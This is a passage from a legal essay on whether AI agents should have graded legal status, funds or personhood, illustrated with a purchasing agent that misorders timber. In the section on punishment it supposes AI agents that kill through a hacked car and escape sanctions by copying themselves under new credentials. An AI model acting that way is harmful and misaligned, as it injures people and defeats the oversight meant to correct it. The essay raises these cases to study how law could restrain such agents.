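Wojtczak warned against assuming a single ranking. In her view, lawyers who compare AI systems to animals or companies rank every entity by its likeness to human beings. Animals are at the bottom of this ranking because they have feelings but lack reason. Present AI systems come next, then companies, which draw on the reason of their members, and then human beings. Under this ranking, an AI system that acquired better reasoning or some feeling would gain rights as it moved up.

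She thinks the picture is wrong because sentience and reason are not the criteria of legal status. Criminal law holds psychopaths responsible, for example, and nobody has direct access to another being's experience. Her own criterion is presence in social life, in any role. A man in a coma meets it because he is still somebody's husband and brother. She considers even a fully autonomous car just a means of travel, but thinks a supervised chatbot plays a social role when it persuades someone to sign a contract.

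Księżak and Wojtczak (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Subjectivity*, apply this to the extent of an AI system's status, which they say should be "punctual, contextual" and limited to activities where the system's social role justifies it. This would suit the purchasing agent, but social presence does not determine which incidents the agent should have. Wojtczak says that when a participant in social life has only instrumental value, whether it should have any legal status depends on the amount and quality of that value. Yet the furniture maker could find its agent extremely useful and still have no reason to want it to be a legal subject.

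### Several axes instead of a ladder

Mocanu repeated Wojtczak's warning in 2022 and developed the gradient in her 2024 thesis, *Beyond Persons and Things*. She returned to it with Pierre Walckiers in the April 2026 issue that Djordjevic and Raptopoulos edited. Mocanu and Walckiers contrast their view with a continuum proposed by the Belgian legal scholar Marie-Sophie De Clippele, which runs in a single line from things to persons through categories such as commons and "subjects of interest". De Clippele uses a continuum of this sort in *Once people, now objects?* (2026) for human remains, which don't fit well as either persons or things.

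Mocanu and Walckiers replace the line with a space that has several axes, which depend on the types of incident that matter for the entities concerned. They took the idea from Joshua Gellers, who had proposed a "multispectral" framework based mainly on common law. In the furniture example, the child would be far along the protection axis and at zero on the contract axis, and the AI agent would be the other way round, so neither would have to rank above the other.

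They also extend Kurki's notion of an incident from legal personhood to legal status in general, which they define as the whole set of legal norms that apply to an entity. Things therefore have a legal status too. Even without partial capacity, the purchasing agent would have one, made up of the rules about who owns it and who pays for its errors. This answers the sorites paradox better than the comparison with colours, because every entity has a place in the space and nobody needs to find the point where status begins.

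But the extension changes what an incident is. A child's incidents include rights that the child holds, whereas a chair's can only be rights and duties that people hold in relation to the chair. If both kinds appear on the same axes, lawyers still need to distinguish a duty owed to the AI agent from a duty owed to its owner, which the old division between persons and things gave them one way to do.

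The 2026 article also considers how much an AI system's status should depend on people's relations with it. The philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel think relations come first. They draw on Emmanuel Levinas, who held that ethics precedes any account of what exists. People respond to a robot pet as a companion before they ask whether it is conscious, and on this view its moral and legal status should start from that response. Mocanu and Walckiers report objections that Levinas was thinking of encounters between human beings, that a case-by-case approach may give little guidance, and that some relations are oppressive. The philosopher Herman Tavani adds that the approach understates the role of real properties in these encounters. Coeckelbergh does allow for properties, as they appear to people in a social setting.

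Mocanu and Walckiers present the gradient as a hybrid of the two approaches. They argue that characteristics such as the ability to communicate make relations possible, and that lawmakers should translate these characteristics into legal capacities that serve socially beneficial aims. This gives characteristics a larger role than they had in 2022, and so makes the theory more vulnerable to Auer's objection. The hybrid also treats relations as a product of capacities, which Coeckelbergh and Gunkel would probably resist. Two copies of the same program can have identical capacities while one orders timber and the other keeps a widower company. Their functions seem to explain the difference between them better than their capacities do.

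Mocanu and Walckiers leave the choice of socially beneficial aims to democratic deliberation and recommend having several legal statuses available at once for different kinds of AI system. They argue that setting a status in advance would spare judges from drawing analogies with rules made for other situations, a practice that can produce different results in similar cases. But the more statuses there are, the more often judges will have to decide which one fits. The article gives no definite list of axes and places no actual system on them, so the furniture maker's lawyer could not use it to work out whether a mistaken order for ten thousand screws binds the firm.

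## An AI agent with its own assets: later proposals and objections

The Commission's expert group objected in 2019 that an AI system cannot pay damages unless it owns something. Later writers respond by proposing to give it a fund. Suppose the furniture maker sets aside €50,000 for its purchasing agent, which then misreads a stock list and orders €180,000 worth of oak cut to unusual sizes. The furniture maker refuses the delivery, and the sawmill loses €120,000 because it can resell the boards for only €60,000. The table shows who would pay under four possible rules. All figures are illustrative.

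| Rule | Agent's fund pays | Furniture maker pays | Insurer pays | Sawmill bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is a tool and has no fund | – | €120,000 | – | – |
| The fund pays and the furniture maker owes nothing more | €50,000 | – | – | €70,000 |
| The fund pays and the furniture maker owes the rest | €50,000 | €70,000 | – | – |
| The fund pays and compulsory insurance covers the rest | €50,000 | – | €70,000 | – |

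The fund was originally the furniture maker's money, so the furniture maker loses at least €50,000 under every rule. The dispute is about the other €70,000.

### From legal subjectivity to personality

A month before Mocanu's article appeared, Novelli, Bongiovanni and Sartor (2021), in *A conceptual framework for legal personality and its application to AI*, described how a legal system could move towards AI personhood in stages. They were concerned with losses that nobody caused by carelessness. Even if an AI system has no defect when it goes on sale and its owner handles it properly, it can still make an expensive mistake in circumstances its training did not prepare it for. They think strict liability can then be too harsh on the owner, and that placing it on producers may discourage innovation.

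The first stage is called legal subjectivity. An entity has it if at least one legal rule gives it a right or a duty, or allows it to acquire one. Legal personality is the more general ability to acquire economic rights and obligations, for example by making contracts. Italian courts have applied legal subjectivity to unborn children, who are not persons under the Civil Code but can be owed damages for injury.

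Novelli and his co-authors suggest that European legislators could recognise a special status for AI systems that meet standards such as safety, reliability and transparency. The law would cap the liability of owners and users and give legal effect to the systems' dealings, even if the resulting rights and duties still belonged to the owners. The next step would be to limit owners' and users' liability, for contracts and for harm, to the resources they have committed to the system, provided they comply with the contracts and commit no fraud. The three authors say one might then conclude that the system is completing the transition to full personality.

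They do not say which AI systems deserve this, because they think lawmakers first need to be clear about what legal personality is for. They borrow an example from the philosopher Hubert Schwyzer, who imagined a country where people play chess by the usual rules but as a religious ritual, so that nobody wins or loses. An observer could not tell the point of the game from the rules alone. Similarly, one cannot tell from a list of a legal person's rights why the law grants them. The reason might be vulnerability, the capacity to act or economic convenience. Their argument resembles Mocanu's appeal to function but allows for more kinds of reason.

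The last step of their route is the least convincing, because a cap on liability does not require a new legal person. They mention themselves that Italian law lets a company set aside part of its assets for a particular business. The furniture maker could set aside €50,000 for the agent's purchases and remain the only debtor. In *Voiko tekoäly olla oikeussubjekti?* ("Can AI be a legal subject?", 2025), Kurki assesses commercial personhood on two scales, independence and separateness of assets, and a cap provides only separateness of assets.

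Novelli and colleagues reply that setting up a dedicated company for every autonomous system might be costly, inefficient and sometimes heavily taxed. But a legislature could lower the fees and taxes without creating a new kind of legal person.

### Mocanu's later proposal

Mocanu endorsed a limited form of this approach in a later paper, "Degrees of AI Personhood". According to the blog post *Legal Personhood Contracts Part 1*, she would give sufficiently capable AI systems a limited capacity to act in law, so they could make transactions binding the assets assigned to them. This capacity would come with civil liability, and creditors could make claims against the same assets.

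Mocanu's model is the *peculium*, the fund that a Roman master let a slave trade with. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues also recommend a "digital peculium" in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025). They compare it to an escrow account and note that the Roman fund capped what the master could owe. Mocanu adds public safeguards. The duty of care would depend on the technical standards a system meets and the certificates it holds, recorded on a distributed ledger (a shared database that no single party controls). She suggests that compulsory insurance may also be necessary, and that the system's income would be taxable.

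The proposal answers the objection that Mocanu reported in 2022 but did not reply to. On her gradient, the purchasing agent would have two incidents, the competence to make contracts and liability for them, both limited to its function and its fund.

The fund also makes it easier to identify the debtor. Alexander and colleagues point out that a single AI system may run on servers in several countries and that developers keep updating their models, so it can be hard to tell whether today's system is the one that caused last month's harm. Even if this is unclear, the sawmill only needs to know which fund backs the order.

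A capped fund is easier to defend for contracts than for accidents. The sawmill can look up the fund before it cuts any wood, and it can ask the furniture maker for a guarantee if €50,000 is too little. A pedestrian hit by a delivery robot could not choose the robot or check its fund beforehand. Insurance is therefore more important for the robot than for the purchasing agent. So is certification, because a court would need a standard for deciding whether a robot had been careless.

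### The liability shield

Few critics of AI personhood mention Mocanu by name. One who does is the blogger who summarised her later paper, who raises objections about punishment and welfare. Most others were writing about electronic persons or limited personality in general, some before she made her proposal, so their arguments apply to her only where she shares the view they criticise.

The legal scholar Nadia Banteka objected in *Artificially Intelligent Persons* (2021) that if AI systems gain personhood as they become more capable, developers can use them as liability shields and will have more reason to release untested systems. She proposed giving more capable systems less personhood instead.

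In the timber example, suppose that checking the agent's orders costs €5,000 a year, and that dropping the checks raises the yearly chance of a €120,000 loss from 1% to 6%. The checks prevent an expected loss of €6,000 a year, so a furniture maker that had to pay in full would keep them. If it could lose only the €50,000 in the fund, the checks would save it just €2,500 a year, and it would do better to drop them, leaving the sawmill with most of the extra risk.

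Mocanu's best reply is compulsory insurance. If an insurer covered the remaining €70,000 and knew that the checks were missing, it would raise its premium by about €3,500 a year, which would again give the furniture maker a reason to have orders checked. Certification could achieve the same result by making the checks a condition of the cap. Both remedies work only if outsiders can tell how risky an agent is. An insurer that could not see whether anyone checked the orders would charge the same premium either way.

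Alexander and colleagues also reply that making an AI system a person need not protect its developer or owner, since employers can be liable for their employees and parents for their children, although employees and children are persons. This is right, but it makes the fund less useful. If the furniture maker must pay whatever the fund cannot, the sawmill is hardly better off than when the agent was a tool. If the furniture maker owes nothing more, the sawmill needs insurance, and insurance does not require the agent to be a person, just as car insurance does not require the car to be one.

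### Whether the agent needs to be a person

Andrea Bertolini and Francesca Episcopo make a broader argument of this kind in *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects?* (2022), published in the same special issue as Mocanu's article. They separate what robots are from how the law could usefully treat them, and hold that the functional reasons do not call for a new kind of legal subject. A speaker quoted in *The Legal Status of AI* (2025), ELTE's summary of a panel discussion, applied similar reasoning to contracts. She cited models for automated contracting from the UN's trade law commission (UNCITRAL) and the European Law Institute, which give legal effect to what machines produce without giving the machines legal standing.

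Existing law even allows claims against property itself. Leibo and colleagues give the example of maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the harm it caused when the owner is out of reach. They treat this as making the ship a legal person. Alexander and colleagues see such claims as a way for courts to deal with property whose owner is unknown or absent. In the American case *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine*, for example, nobody thought the casks had rights. If Alexander and colleagues are right, a legislature could let the sawmill claim directly against the agent's fund without making the agent a legal person.

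This is probably the strongest objection to Mocanu's later proposal. She could answer that one status, set out in advance, is easier for the sawmill to understand than a mixture of company law, insurance and special claims on property. That would depend on the details of the statute and on how many different statuses the law offered.

### Agents that nobody can punish

The blogger thinks Mocanu, like Novelli and his co-authors, focuses too much on civil liability. If a company's directors pay for a murder, the state can imprison them and dissolve the company. A Roman court could punish a murderous slave, and the master too if he had ordered the killing. But if an AI agent hacked a self-driving car and used it to kill someone, emptying the agent's fund and billing its insurer would not stop it from doing so again.

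The objection is more serious for an agent without an owner than for one whose owner can switch it off and face prosecution for what it does. Leibo and colleagues expect ownerless agents to become common. They imagine an AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. They want the law to sanction the AI itself, which could include seizing its capital, cutting off its network access or revoking its registration to do business.

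They also note that an agent could escape punishment by copying itself and getting new credentials, much as a dishonest trader abandons an indebted company and starts a "phoenix company" in its place. They therefore suggest recording which agent created which, and consider putting new agents made by sanctioned operators on probation. One version of their scheme would punish only the agent at fault. Another would also have consequences for its supervisors and the organisation it belongs to, so that they have a reason to watch it. In both, the companies that supply the underlying models would check whether an agent was in good standing before serving it. An agent that ran a freely downloadable model on its own server could avoid this check.

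Assigned assets might also help to restrain agents through deterrence. Leibo's group cites Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein's argument that property makes deterrence possible by giving AI systems something to lose. Alexander and her colleagues describe an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish offered Anthropic's model Claude financial incentives and then gave money to a charity of its "choosing". Alexander's group suggests that such offers could work more reliably if Claude held assets in its own name. The purchasing agent's €50,000 would deter it only if losing the money interfered with something it was trying to achieve.

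Leibo's group, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, divides up personhood much as Kurki and Mocanu do. They say their view resembles Kurki's but puts more emphasis on how freely a society can rearrange the bundle, so that an AI could be sanctioned without being able to vote. They took the idea from Edella Schlager and Elinor Ostrom's research on property, which showed that a community may let someone use land but not sell it. They ask which obligations it would be useful to give an AI in a particular setting, not what a person really is.

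For the timber order, this would lead to much the same result as Mocanu's proposal, a registered agent backed by money. The two approaches would differ more over a status that worked well in practice but was hard to reconcile with the rest of the law. Leibo and his co-authors would have little reason to object to such a status, but Mocanu would, because she criticised the EU for solving one problem at a time and wants a coherent concept of personhood. She also has a firm rule that legislators cannot take human rights away, whereas under a purely pragmatic theory any such rule would have to be justified by its usefulness.

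### Companies, hybrids and the wrong kind of person

Sergio Avila Negri objects in *Robot as Legal Person* (2021), also part of the special issue, that it is misleading to compare AI systems with companies, a comparison that makes legal personhood for AI look less radical. One reason to agree is that companies consist of people. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) similarly observes that the religious, governmental and intergovernmental bodies that act as legal persons are all groups of people. The furniture maker can decide to buy oak because its directors can, whereas if its agent were a legal person, there might be nobody inside it to make the decision.

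Alexander and colleagues develop this into an argument against limited personhood. They distinguish fictional persons, such as companies, which the law creates for its own purposes and can dissolve, from non-fictional persons, such as human beings, whom the law only recognises. A man who runs an art supply business is distinct from it, so a court can dissolve the business without dissolving him. Similarly, a legislature could create a company to handle an AI system's affairs, but the system would still be an object and would have no right to control the company.

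They discuss an AI that would be a legal subject only for particular purposes, with its own assets and insurance but no constitutional rights. This is very close to Mocanu's later proposal, although they discuss the idea in general and cite only a blog post of hers on the ethics of AI personhood. They think such a hybrid is incoherent because it places rights in the machine itself, as if the machine were a person by nature, but lets the legislature choose and revoke those rights, as if it were a company. In their view, the law can create a person only by appointing existing people to act for it.

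The German precedents for partial capacity only partly support the proposals. Founders act for a preliminary company, owners act for a homeowners' association, and an unborn child will become a human being with full rights. None of these is a machine that acts for itself, so the precedents show that partial capacity is possible but not that it suits AI.

But the claim that a created person needs people to act for it is doubtful when that person is an AI agent. A company needs directors because it cannot read a stock list or send an order itself. The purchasing agent can do both, so a statute could give its orders legal effect without appointing anyone to place them. Alexander and her co-authors reply that the law does not treat objects as capable of speech, but that describes the present law, which the statute would change.

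They also disagree with Mocanu less than it first appears. They think existing AI systems, including large language models, should remain objects, because making them persons would cause more legal confusion than it resolved. They favour non-fictional personhood only for some future systems, once people want to marry robots, leave them money or free them. They say the kind of personhood companies have would not be enough for these cases, just as the remedy for slavery was to free the slaves, not to set up companies with controlling interests in them.

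### The agent's own interests

The blogger's other objection to Mocanu is that a status modelled on the Roman slave's could be deeply wrong if the AI could feel joy and suffering. That status would let the furniture maker profit from the agent's work and delete it at will. The blogger accepts that nothing in Mocanu's proposal rules out welfare standards or even emancipation, but thinks a theory with slavery as its closest precedent should discuss them.

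One possible answer under the gradient theory is that the purchasing agent would have only active incidents, which Kurki does not tie to ultimate value in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*. If the agent later turned out to have interests that mattered in themselves, legislators could add passive incidents, such as protection from deletion.

Legislatures could also remove the rights they had granted. Mocanu's one firm limit protects only human beings, so an AI that could suffer would depend on the legislature's goodwill. This is a central reason Alexander and colleagues reject company-style personhood for such a being, since a right not to be enslaved is meant to be one that nobody can take away. Mocanu could extend her limit to any being with ultimate value, but she would have to return to the moral question she set aside in 2022.

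### Political resistance

In the United States, some legislators want to rule out AI personhood in advance. Alexander and colleagues cite Utah's H.B. 249 (2024) as a recent example of a law that denies AI systems personhood. The Substack essay *Different Strokes for Different Folks...er, Persons* reports similar "exclusion bills" in a dozen states. It also quotes the Pro-Human AI Declaration of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI: "AI systems must not be granted legal personhood".

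Some of the opposition is religious or draws on natural rights. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, writes that the American tradition reserved rights such as free speech for human beings because of beliefs about their created nature. He warns that lawyers argue by analogy and could build a case for AI personhood on existing law. According to *Different Strokes for Different Folks...er, Persons*, Pope Leo XIV argues in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, that AI lacks the moral conscience it would need to bear responsibility as people do. But Mocanu's proposal would only require the purchasing agent to pay from its fund, and companies already pay damages without having a conscience. Still, a payment to the sawmill would not identify anyone who should have checked the order.

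A ban on AI personhood might not prevent a legislature or court from giving the purchasing agent its limited powers. On Schirmer's view, partial capacity is an alternative to personality, so the ban might not affect it, but on Mocanu's view it is a degree of personhood, which the ban might forbid. Legislators who want to exclude partial capacity as well as personhood would have to say which incidents an AI system may not have.
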